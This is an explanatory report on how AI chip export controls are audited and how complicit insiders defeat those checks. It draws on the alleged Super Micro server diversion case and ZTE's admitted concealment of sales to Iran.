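# Auditing AI chip export compliance when the audited company is complicit

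## How AI chip exports are checked, and what complicity changes

AI chips are processors that perform the huge numbers of parallel calculations that artificial intelligence models require. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022, mainly to keep computing power from Chinese military, intelligence and weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions, which are part of the broader Export Administration Regulations. Sellers, their suppliers and governments compare where chips end up with the destination in their paperwork to detect diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a destination, user or use that the rules forbid.

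Most of these checks rely on evidence from the audited company, whose staff fill in the forms, keep the stock list and unlock the warehouse. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it works poorly when the company is complicit, because the same people then supply both the goods and the evidence about them. A complicit company is one that knowingly takes part in the diversion or in hiding it. How poorly the checks work depends on who is complicit and what the checker wants to find out.

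### The path of one server

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry manufactures it, and a packaging firm encloses and tests it. The designer knows how many chips it ordered and which server makers bought them, while the foundry and the packager have their own production counts. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise by a permitted route. In November 2026 BIS narrowed those routes according to where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

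The server maker installs the chips, often eight to a machine, and gives the machine a serial number. Its files link that number to a purchase order, an invoice and a named customer. If the maker sells through a distributor, it may know only the distributor, which knows the next customer. Freight companies and customs authorities hold a recipient's name and a description of the goods for each border crossing. After delivery, almost all the records are on the buyer's side. The buyer keeps the stock list and any resale papers. The data centre has floor plans, power readings and network logs. If its operator rents the machine out, the operator also has the account and billing details of a remote user, who may live on another continent.

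The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described one alleged smuggling route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that servers, many of them assembled in the US, went to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to a buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. According to the indictment, people inside the manufacturer worked with the buyer's executives on false records that named the buyer as the end user, the organisation that finally holds and uses the chips. With those records in place, the file would have looked complete to the manufacturer's compliance staff.

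### When a seller needs a licence

US law covers three kinds of transaction. An export takes the server out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the third, a transfer within a country, as a change in end use or end user. So a server in Malaysia can stay in the same rack and still count as diverted from the day a forbidden customer takes it over.

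Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the destination, on who owns the company at the other end, and on the use.

Exporting advanced AI chips to China, Macau and many other countries requires a licence. Since 19 November 2026, those countries have included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS found an unacceptable risk of diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent and the exporter files reports.

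Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for AI chip exports to any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Paris as well as its head office. Some exporters came to doubt that the requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed it, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it does.

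A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in those countries. The November 2026 rule extended this requirement to certain data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Chips that require an export licence can still be shipped if BIS grants one. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, so the audited party carries out that check itself.

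### What "knowledge" and "red flags" mean

Much of the law depends on what a seller knows, and the regulations define knowledge broadly. A post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog reproduces the definition, which includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

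BIS's guidance on applying this standard, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells firms to look first for red flags, meaning suspicious circumstances in a transaction. A seller who sees a red flag has to look into it, but otherwise may generally take the customer's word and repeat it in official filings.

The general red flags in BIS's training slides include a customer who does not know how the product performs but still wants it, a customer who declines routine installation, and an order whose final destination is a freight forwarder. The 2025 guidance added eleven more for AI chips, including a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, a bulk order with a home address, and a company with almost no online presence.

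Two of the eleven signs depend on the buyer's own assurances, which a complicit buyer will give. One arises when a data centre "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and the other when a cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters. Signs that a seller can check without asking the customer are more useful, such as an address that matches one on a US government restricted-party list. BIS also sends letters warning companies and universities about particular parties, and those warnings don't depend on the buyer's paperwork.

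### Three layers of checking

BIS advises sellers to screen customers before a sale by checking when the customer was founded and who owns it, and by getting a signed certificate that names the end user and the intended use. Sellers should also ask the data centre for a written statement that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. Sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of these servers call for extra scrutiny. The guidance treats a site visit or the use of an independent certified auditor as best practice, not as a condition of sale.

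After delivery, the seller may audit the buyer. Its staff, or a firm it hires, visit the buyer's premises, count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. The seller has the advantage of a good list of what it shipped, but it needs the buyer's permission to visit and usually wants to sell the buyer more.

The last layer is the government end-use check, which officials make either before granting a licence or after the goods have shipped. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the declared address to see whether the goods are there. Officials have legal powers that a seller lacks, but they check only a fraction of shipments.

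These three checks are not independent if they all rely on the same certificate and the same warehouse. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that the conspirators showed some of the same dummy servers (non-working replicas) first to the manufacturer's auditors and later to Commerce Department inspectors. If that is right, the inspectors' visit added much less assurance than a second check should.

*The dummy server and the chip war* (The Next Web, 2026) argues that the controls rely "almost entirely" on the buyer's declared end use and on the compliance of every intermediary. This is roughly accurate for routine checks, but it leaves out what investigators can do once they have a reason to look. The indictment, for example, drew on surveillance footage and the content of encrypted messages.

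### Four facts, and the evidence for each

"Are the servers there?" is really several questions, and a checker who answers one can easily believe that the others are answered too.

- **Existence.** There are physical machines, in the number on the invoice. A head count goes some way, but a count of sealed boxes establishes only that there are boxes.
- **Identity.** These machines are the ones the seller shipped. Inspectors usually rely on serial-number labels, which people can move from one machine to another. Switching the server on and reading the numbers in its electronics is better, and a cryptographic reply from the chip itself is better still.
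- **Location.** The machines are at the declared address. A visit establishes this for the day of the visit. A photograph or a remote video call may not establish it at all.
- **Use.** The declared end user, and nobody forbidden, is running work on them. Nothing about the outside of a server bears on this. The evidence lies in contracts, customer accounts and network logs, nearly all of which the data centre's operator keeps.

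Power readings are better evidence for some of the four than for others. A utility's record of heavy, steady consumption is good evidence, from outside the company, that a large computing load exists at an address. It is little help in establishing whose serial numbers are on the machines, and it doesn't show who has logged in.

### Who is complicit

In the simplest case, only the buyer is complicit. It may be a front company that deceives the seller by posing as the end user while acquiring goods for someone else. In the second case, an insider at the seller helps the buyer. The insider is an employee, director or contractor who uses that position to defeat the company's controls, and can vouch for the customer, push the order through and warn of an audit. Prosecutors alleged this in the server case, and the indictment did not name the manufacturer as a defendant.

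An auditor can be complicit too. The Next Web reports an allegation that an auditor from the manufacturer was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense" when he should have been at an inspection. If true, this could as easily have been laziness as collusion, and the buyer would have gained the same either way. The worst case is when the seller's leaders are complicit, because they choose the auditors, control the records and decide what the compliance staff may look at.

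Every row of the table covers a case in which the buyer is complicit. The last column lists checks that rely on evidence the complicit parties don't control. These checks may still work poorly in practice.

| Who takes part | Evidence no longer safe to rely on | Checks that still have outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | End-user certificate, buyer's stock list, labels and machines on display | Screening against ownership registers and restricted-party lists; seller's audit, if it tests machines against the seller's own shipping file; government check, if officials do the same |
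| Buyer and an insider at the seller | Also the customer file, order approvals and audit timing | Audit by staff whom the insider can neither direct nor forewarn; comparison with freight and customs records; government check on the same condition |
| Buyer and the auditor | Also the audit report, its counts and photographs | Screening by the seller; a repeat audit by people with no tie to the first; government check |
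| Buyer and the seller's leadership | Also all of the seller's records and any auditor it picks | Comparison of the chip designer's sales records with customs data; government check that does not start from the seller's file; reports from employees |

Every row includes government checks, but always with a stated or implied condition. If the seller and buyer are both complicit, an official who compares the seller's list with the labels in the buyer's warehouse has no independent evidence.

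### The salesperson who does not ask

Complicity differs from negligence in what a person knows, which is often hard for outsiders to see. For example, a salesperson might get an order for 300 AI servers from a four-month-old company that doesn't want help with installation and gives a freight forwarder's address for delivery. The salesperson thinks the servers are probably going to China, has a commission at stake, and decides not to ask.

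On these facts the salesperson is complicit, despite having forged nothing and told no lies. BIS's advice on red flags includes an instruction not to "self-blind", that is, not to shut out information in order to stay ignorant, and the definition of knowledge covers a person who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. If the salesperson had never read the address, or had not known what a freight forwarder was, this would be carelessness instead.

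The order file would look the same either way, so an auditor who finds the blank fields learns that the control failed but needs messages or a colleague's account to learn why. It is also unclear whether the company "knows" what the salesperson knows. The Export Law Blog pointed out, in a discussion of an older case, that the definition of knowledge does not specify when a company knows something or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the employer's, which helps a seller that wants to stay ignorant.

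### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents time on a server in Malaysia gets much the same computing power as one that has the server shipped to Shanghai. For years the law treated the two differently. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the difference to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. Data centres outside China could therefore rent to Chinese customers. The main exception was that, under the 2025 guidance, a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a model trained on the chips would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

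It was unclear how far BIS's power over rentals extended. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing power and that Congress should give BIS authority over it. The House took up a bill to do so on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

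Under the current law, the BIS rule of 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Sites that share work over a network are counted together towards the threshold.

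The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, the change of use counts as a transfer and the operator needs a licence. Operators who were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt.

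*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole. Wiley Rein is more exact in saying that it "materially narrows" the old carve-out without overturning it, since rentals below the threshold mostly remain outside the licence requirement. The legality of past rentals is less settled. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about it "contestable", so an auditor who finds a Chinese tenant in last year's accounts may not be able to tell whether the rental broke the law.

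## Court records: the Super Micro servers

The fullest public account of insiders at a seller defeating these checks comes from a criminal case in Manhattan, *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun* (1:26-cr-00100). The indictment, filed on 17 March 2026 and made public two days later, does not name the manufacturer. Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary with references to the indictment.

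The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three people with conspiring to violate the export control statute, to smuggle goods out of the country and to defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

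Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains at large. No jury has heard the evidence, so almost every detail of the scheme is still an allegation.

### The route and the money

The indictment refers to the buyer in Southeast Asia only as "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives to place orders for servers containing Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips. The servers then allegedly went through Taiwan to Company-1 and on to China in unmarked boxes. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

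Company-1's purchases from Super Micro grew very fast. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports from the indictment that Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, spending $99.7 million. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought servers worth about $2.5 billion. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, about five times what Company-1 spent in all of fiscal 2024.

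Prosecutors give $2.5 billion as the total that Company-1 bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors do allege a conspiracy worth billions, but the $510 million is the only part for which their public summary gives both a value and a date of diversion.

The rush that spring was probably a response to new chip restrictions, which the US government announced in January 2025 and which were due to start on 13 May. Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", and a few days later offered to ship a whole order of 512 B200s by February. A seller with lawful orders would have had the same reason to hurry, so these messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing without evidence that Liaw knew where the servers were going.

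On 8 December 2026, prosecutors widened the case by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao with conspiring with Liaw and Chang, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly helped finance the purchases (International Business Times, *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'*, 2026). He also allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China (AFP in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). These allegations do not establish that Megaspeed is Company-1. If prosecutors are right about Shao, at least one more layer separated the buyer named on the order from the people who wanted the servers.

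### Six controls and where their evidence came from

Company-1 had to get past six controls between the first order and the last inspection. The table shows the purpose of each control and whose evidence it used, according to prosecutors. The purposes are partly inferred from the kind of check.

| Control | What it was meant to prove | Evidence it relied on | Who allegedly supplied the evidence |
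|---|---|---|---|
| End-user papers | Company-1 would keep and use the servers | Orders, records and messages naming it as end user | Company-1's executives and the defendants |
| Shipment holds | Compliance staff's doubts had an answer before more servers left | Not stated in public accounts | Not stated; Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds |
| Proof of capacity | Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases | Lease agreements | Company-1, with Chang's help |
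| Audit of late 2024 | Company-1 still had the servers | The findings of a Super Micro employee | An auditor whom Chang arranged |
| Count of August 2025 | Company-1 still had the servers, on a stricter test | Machines on display in three warehouses | Sun and Chang, who staged them |
| Commerce inspection, December 2025 | The servers were where the papers placed them | Machines, serial-number stickers and spoken answers | Sun and another broker |

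Super Micro's staff had to approve each allocation of servers, and the allegedly false end-user records they relied on came from both the customer and Super Micro's own account manager. Staff would have learned nothing by comparing the two versions, because they matched.

Screening the customer's name has a similar weakness. On 8 December 2026, Super Micro responded to the new charges by stressing that it had long since banned dealings with Megaspeed, according to the Taiwanese technology news site DIGITIMES (*美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易*, 2026). Such a ban only stops orders placed in Megaspeed's name, and prosecutors allege that Shao's companies helped to arrange orders in someone else's name. It is unclear whether the ban was in force when Company-1 was buying.

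**Shipment holds.** As Company-1's purchases grew, the compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. The public accounts leave out how many holds there were, who had the authority to release them, and what reason that person accepted. Those details would help show whether holds were lifted through deceit, such as forged answers, or because a manager outranked the compliance staff.

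Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had the data-centre space for its servers. Even a genuine lease is weak evidence of capacity, because it shows a right to occupy a building, not that the building can run the servers. The landlord would have known whether the lease was real, and the electricity supplier would have known whether the building had enough power. Neither was part of the alleged scheme, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone from Super Micro asked them.

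Super Micro's compliance team began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who was also a Super Micro employee, to inspect whether Company-1 still had its servers, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had resigned that October as the auditor of Super Micro's own books, but this was a separate matter.

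### The count of August 2025

Before the next audit, which was meant to be more rigorous, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers in Super Micro boxes. Sun wrote that the work would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Gerut says there were hundreds of dummy servers for this audit. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers to "thousands" but doesn't say how many were for each visit.

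The audit recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly, and Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. According to the indictment, a member of Super Micro's compliance staff was off site during the audit, at Company-1's expense.

Prosecutors defined the dummies as non-working servers, so switching one on should have exposed it. The public accounts don't show whether the auditors tried this or opened the boxes, or how many servers should have been there. If Company-1's $2.5 billion had bought only these 2,107 machines, each would have cost about $1.2 million, which is high for an eight-chip server. Company-1 may have made some of the purchases after August, but the count quite possibly covered only part of what it had bought by then.

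Company-1 had documents to show that it had data-centre space, yet more than 2,000 of its servers were apparently sitting in warehouses while it ordered more. This was also odd, and noticing it required no technical test. A buyer might have an innocent reason, such as a construction delay. But AI servers lose value quickly as new chips come out, so a customer who buys more while leaving so many idle should have to explain why. The count was weak evidence of existence and no evidence of use, two of the four facts that an auditor may want to establish.

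### The Commerce inspection of December 2025

Four months later, a BIS officer came to do a post-shipment verification. Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another broker at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) dates the key recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. According to prosecutors, the two men unboxed dummy servers, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes.

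Some of these were the same dummies that Super Micro's auditors had seen in August. Sun then allegedly met the officer, introduced himself as "Michael", and answered questions as though he worked for Company-1's law firm.

The moved stickers could have fooled even an officer with a perfect list of serial numbers, but it is less clear whether they fooled this one. The U.S. Attorney's Office writes only that the conspirators staged the dummies "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. Super Micro's chief executive went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), writing that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". Prosecutors have not publicly conceded that federal authorities were deceived.

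### What exposed the scheme

The public record does not show what first led investigators to Company-1 or who owned the cameras in the warehouse. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that investigators obtained the footage but does not say where they got it.

The lesson about inspections depends on how and when investigators got the recordings. If the cameras belonged to the warehouse's owner and investigators collected the recordings afterwards, the inspection may have started the inquiry, or at least produced its best evidence. If investigators had installed the cameras or already had access to them, they suspected Company-1 before the officer arrived, and the inspection may have been partly a test of how the suspects would react. A tip from an employee or a broker would fit either version.

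The messages raise the same difficulty. The defendants allegedly used encrypted apps, yet prosecutors can quote their messages at length. Investigators usually get such messages from a seized phone or from somebody in the conversation, but the published accounts do not identify the source. The indictment came less than three months after the recording of 18 December, which is quick for a case covering two years of orders. That makes it more plausible, though not proven, that the investigation started earlier. For now, it would be a mistake to cite this case as either a success or a clear failure of post-shipment verification.

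### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to a court filing that appeared the next day and was cited in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* refers to newly unsealed court documents. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. This might be the date of a later filing, but it cannot be the date of the plea, which the press had reported a month before.

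Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to export servers without the required licences, to smuggle goods, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. The first three match the conspiracies in the March indictment. A guilty plea admits the elements of an offence, not every statement in an indictment, and the press reports do not quote what Sun told the judge. Conspiracy requires at least one partner, but Sun's need not have been Liaw or Chang, since prosecutors allege that other brokers and Company-1's executives also took part.

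Sun may give evidence about all of them. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal, and EconoTimes adds that it requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He would probably testify before his sentencing, set for 8 September 2027, so a jury would have to bear in mind that he was hoping for a shorter sentence.

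The date of Liaw's jury trial is uncertain. Patel reports that it moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, but did not call this a trial. The May date comes from the more recent report, but neither article quotes a scheduling order, and the new charge against Shao could change the timetable again.

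The case against Liaw depends mainly on what he knew. The messages the press has quoted most are only suggestive. In March 2025 a Company-1 executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally". Liaw allegedly reassured the executive and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent him a Justice Department release about arrests for chip smuggling, and he replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis. A sales executive who was only nervous about the market might have written these things, and "spectacular" is a natural reply to news of a clean audit if the person replying believes the audit.

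Prosecutors allege that other messages discussed where in China the servers should go and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team. If they can show that Liaw wrote or read those messages, an innocent explanation would be very hard to defend. The summary attributes the messages to the defendants and others as a group, so it is unclear from the summary how many of them Liaw saw.

Chang allegedly dealt more directly with the compliance controls. He is the one prosecutors connect with the leases, the "friendly" auditor and access to the warehouses. He has not answered the charges in court. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought a separate case against nine people over diverted servers.

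### The board's investigation

Super Micro's independent directors ran their own inquiry, led by Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson conducted the inquiry and hired AlixPartners as forensic accountants. Super Micro announced the results on 20 August 2026 (Supermicro, 2026).

The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection" of other customers for restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, or of any actual diversion of restricted products by the company. They did not find that the company had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties or places. They also found no evidence that the possible diversion had made past financial statements unreliable.

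The words "current" and "directly" limit how reassuring these findings are. "Current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director until March, and "directly" excludes sales through an intermediary, which is how the scheme allegedly worked. The findings and the indictment could therefore both be accurate.

The company also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. So the investigators found misconduct by people other than the three men whom prosecutors had charged. The announcement doesn't say what these employees had done, and a breach of policy can be far less serious than taking part in diversion. But a server maker's support staff deal with faults and repairs, and may learn where a machine really is.

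Super Micro didn't publish the report itself either. The announcement does not include the number of dismissals, any names, the recommendations the board adopted, or who released the shipment holds. It also doesn't explain how the other customers were selected, which is important for judging whether Company-1 was the only buyer of its kind.

Super Micro states that its compliance personnel "acted in good faith", with the support of management. This finding is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that one Super Micro employee was a "friendly" auditor and that a compliance worker was accepting Company-1's hospitality during the August count. The investigators may have concluded that the auditor was careless rather than corrupt, or may not have counted him as compliance staff, but an outsider cannot tell without the report.

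### Was Super Micro a victim?

Liang wrote that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three men. The prosecutors' account supports this. They describe the compliance team as a target of the deception, and it's hard to see why anyone would hire 100 people to stage dummy servers if the company's staff knew the truth. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which cut ties with the three men soon after the indictment and says it is cooperating with the government.

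The claim is harder to accept for the company as a whole. Super Micro was paid for the servers, so the alleged fraud brought it revenue. US law can hold a company criminally liable for what employees do within their jobs and partly for its benefit, and it is hard to separate a company from a co-founder who sits on its board. Super Micro is not a defendant, but that does not mean it has been cleared, and the company refers to "ongoing investigations" by the authorities.

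Super Micro had also had a warning in 2006, when it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut reports that it made six shipments through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003 without the required licences. Officials said that one of its senior sales managers knew, or should have known, that such sales were banned. The company paid a fine of $150,000 and about $305,000 in two civil settlements. It set up an internal export control programme before the authorities formally brought charges. None of the founders was named or charged. The sums were tiny compared with those in the present case, but the method was much the same, with a buyer in a permitted country acting for a forbidden customer.

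Liaw's history bears on the board's judgement. He left after an accounting scandal in 2018, came back as an adviser in 2021, returned to a senior executive post in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. In 2024 the short-seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a company's shares fall, accused Super Micro of extensive sanctions evasion. According to The Stack, the company "vehemently denied" this. The accusation is not evidence that the present charges are true, but it gave the directors a public reason to scrutinise export sales while Company-1's orders were growing.

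On the present evidence, the compliance team was probably a victim. The company seems to have been deceived by some of its own people and to have profited from what they allegedly did.

### Could an honest compliance team have stopped it?

An honest team could probably have overcome Chang's interference, because his influence was local. He could help with leases, arrange a convenient auditor and manage access to a warehouse. Staff in California could have found the landlord's number themselves and called, sent people with no link to the Taiwan office, and given Company-1 only a day's notice of the visit. That would have made it difficult to organize an operation that needed shuttle buses and forklift drivers. At the warehouse, the team could have chosen several machines and asked to see them running. None of these steps requires police powers. If Company-1 had refused, Super Micro could have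 refused to ship, which a customer that wanted this many servers would have found hard to ignore.

Liaw would have posed a different problem because he was a vice president who had founded the company and sat on its board. He could have told junior staff that a customer was sound, complained that a hold was costing sales, and asked why they were still bothering an important buyer. The staff might have given way even if they were unconvinced. To resist him, they would have needed the sole right to release a hold and a way to reach the independent directors without going through him. The public accounts do not show whether they had either. Better evidence would also have helped, since a hold is much easier to defend with a photograph of an empty data centre than with a bad feeling about a customer.

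Timing mattered as much as rank. The strict count took place in August 2025, about three months after at least $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China. Even if the auditors had exposed every dummy server, they could have stopped the next orders but not recovered those machines. The late 2024 audit came before the spring rush, as did at least some of the staff's chances to hold shipments. If servers were already missing by then, an independent auditor could have switched on a few machines and given the compliance team grounds to stop the largest known shipments.

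## Court records: forged papers and hidden files in other cases

The case against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the best-documented example of diversion run by a company's own leaders. It involved network equipment for Iran, not AI chips, but ZTE has admitted the facts, so they are firmer evidence than the allegations against Liaw and Chang in the Super Micro case.

### How ZTE deceived its own advisers

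Between January 2010 and January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of US-origin items to Iran without licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*. The items were parts for two network projects, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. ZTE planned to buy them through a small firm it had funded and taken over. Managers called the firm an "isolation company" because it would stand between ZTE and the American goods.

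In the end ZTE bought and shipped the parts itself, in containers that also held its own products. It left the American items off the customs declarations but kept them on the packing lists inside the containers. An inspector who opened a container and compared the two documents could have spotted the difference.

ZTE paused the sales after Reuters exposed them in March 2012. It later resumed them through a new isolation company while a US grand jury was investigating, and kept shipping until January 2016.

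ZTE hired outside lawyers to deal with the US government, and the lawyers hired a forensic accounting firm to examine the Iranian sales. ZTE told the lawyers that its Iranian business had ended, and they repeated this to federal agents at meetings between August 2014 and January 2016. Neither the lawyers nor the accountants appear to have known that it was false.

In early 2016, ZTE set up a "contract data induction team" of about 13 employees to deceive the accountants. The team removed all data on the renewed sales from the company's databases, and ZTE automatically deleted the team's emails every night. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for talking, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

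The outside accountants were working on databases that ZTE could edit. Comparing one ZTE file with another would not reveal a sale that ZTE's team had deleted from both. The accountants needed records that ZTE could not change, such as a supplier's invoices, a freight company's bookings or a backup made before the deletions began.

The Commerce Department blocked US exports to ZTE in March 2016, IndustryWeek reported. ZTE began to correct its statements a month later, on 6 April. BIS later wrote that ZTE admitted guilt only when "compelled by circumstances". The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that losing American parts was one of those circumstances.

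ZTE pleaded guilty on 22 March 2017 to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It agreed to pay about $892 million to three US agencies. BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year ban on US exports to ZTE, on condition that the company told the truth from then on.

### The 39 employees

ZTE had already violated the intent of that condition, and it soon violated the terms too. In November 2016 it wrote to the government that it was disciplining staff involved in the scheme, and in July 2017 it wrote again to confirm that it had done so. The two letters covered 39 people. Some had left the company as early as 2012, and including them made the list look longer.

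On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for the current job, pay and bonuses of everyone mentioned in the letters. ZTE's lawyers admitted on 6 March that both letters contained false statements. ZTE had sent the reprimands only after BIS's request, and all but one of the relevant employees had received a 2016 bonus. BIS imposed the seven-year ban that April.

ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk destroying the company to avoid sending a few reprimands and docking some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. An auditor should be cautious about the argument that a company has too much to lose by lying. That argument holds only if somebody weighed the whole company's interests, but managers who simply didn't want to punish their colleagues may have made the decision.

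BIS's request worked because it was for pay records instead of another assurance. ZTE could have forged the pay records too, just as it had altered its sales databases, but they would have had to match its payroll and bank payments.

### What the monitors could see

The plea deal put ZTE under an outside monitor for three years. The first draft let ZTE propose three candidates, from whom the Justice Department would choose. Judge Ed Kinkeade instead picked James Stanton, a Dallas lawyer and former state judge. *Judicial Scrutiny of Corporate Monitors* (Levine, Rohlik and Gramer, 2017) compares the draft with the judge's version. His version gave the court control over the monitor's work plan and any dispute about it, and the monitor filed his reports with the court as well as with ZTE's board.

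This made the monitor more independent of ZTE, but no better equipped to find diversion. Freifeld (2017), in *U.S. experts resign from monitoring China's ZTE Corp*, reports that Stanton had no experience of US trade controls. He hired two specialist consulting firms, which clashed with him and left within months. One of Freifeld's sources said he had at first restricted their access to ZTE's documents and officials. He then turned to Ernst & Young, which had a conflict of interest because it had audited ZTE's accounts since 2004.

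Chinese law limited what any monitor could see. The plea terms allowed for China's state-secrets rules, which one lawyer told IndustryWeek cover "like, everything". The lawyer thought this reasonable, since a US court can't make a company break its own country's law. But a monitor can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a file because it is secret or because it is incriminating.

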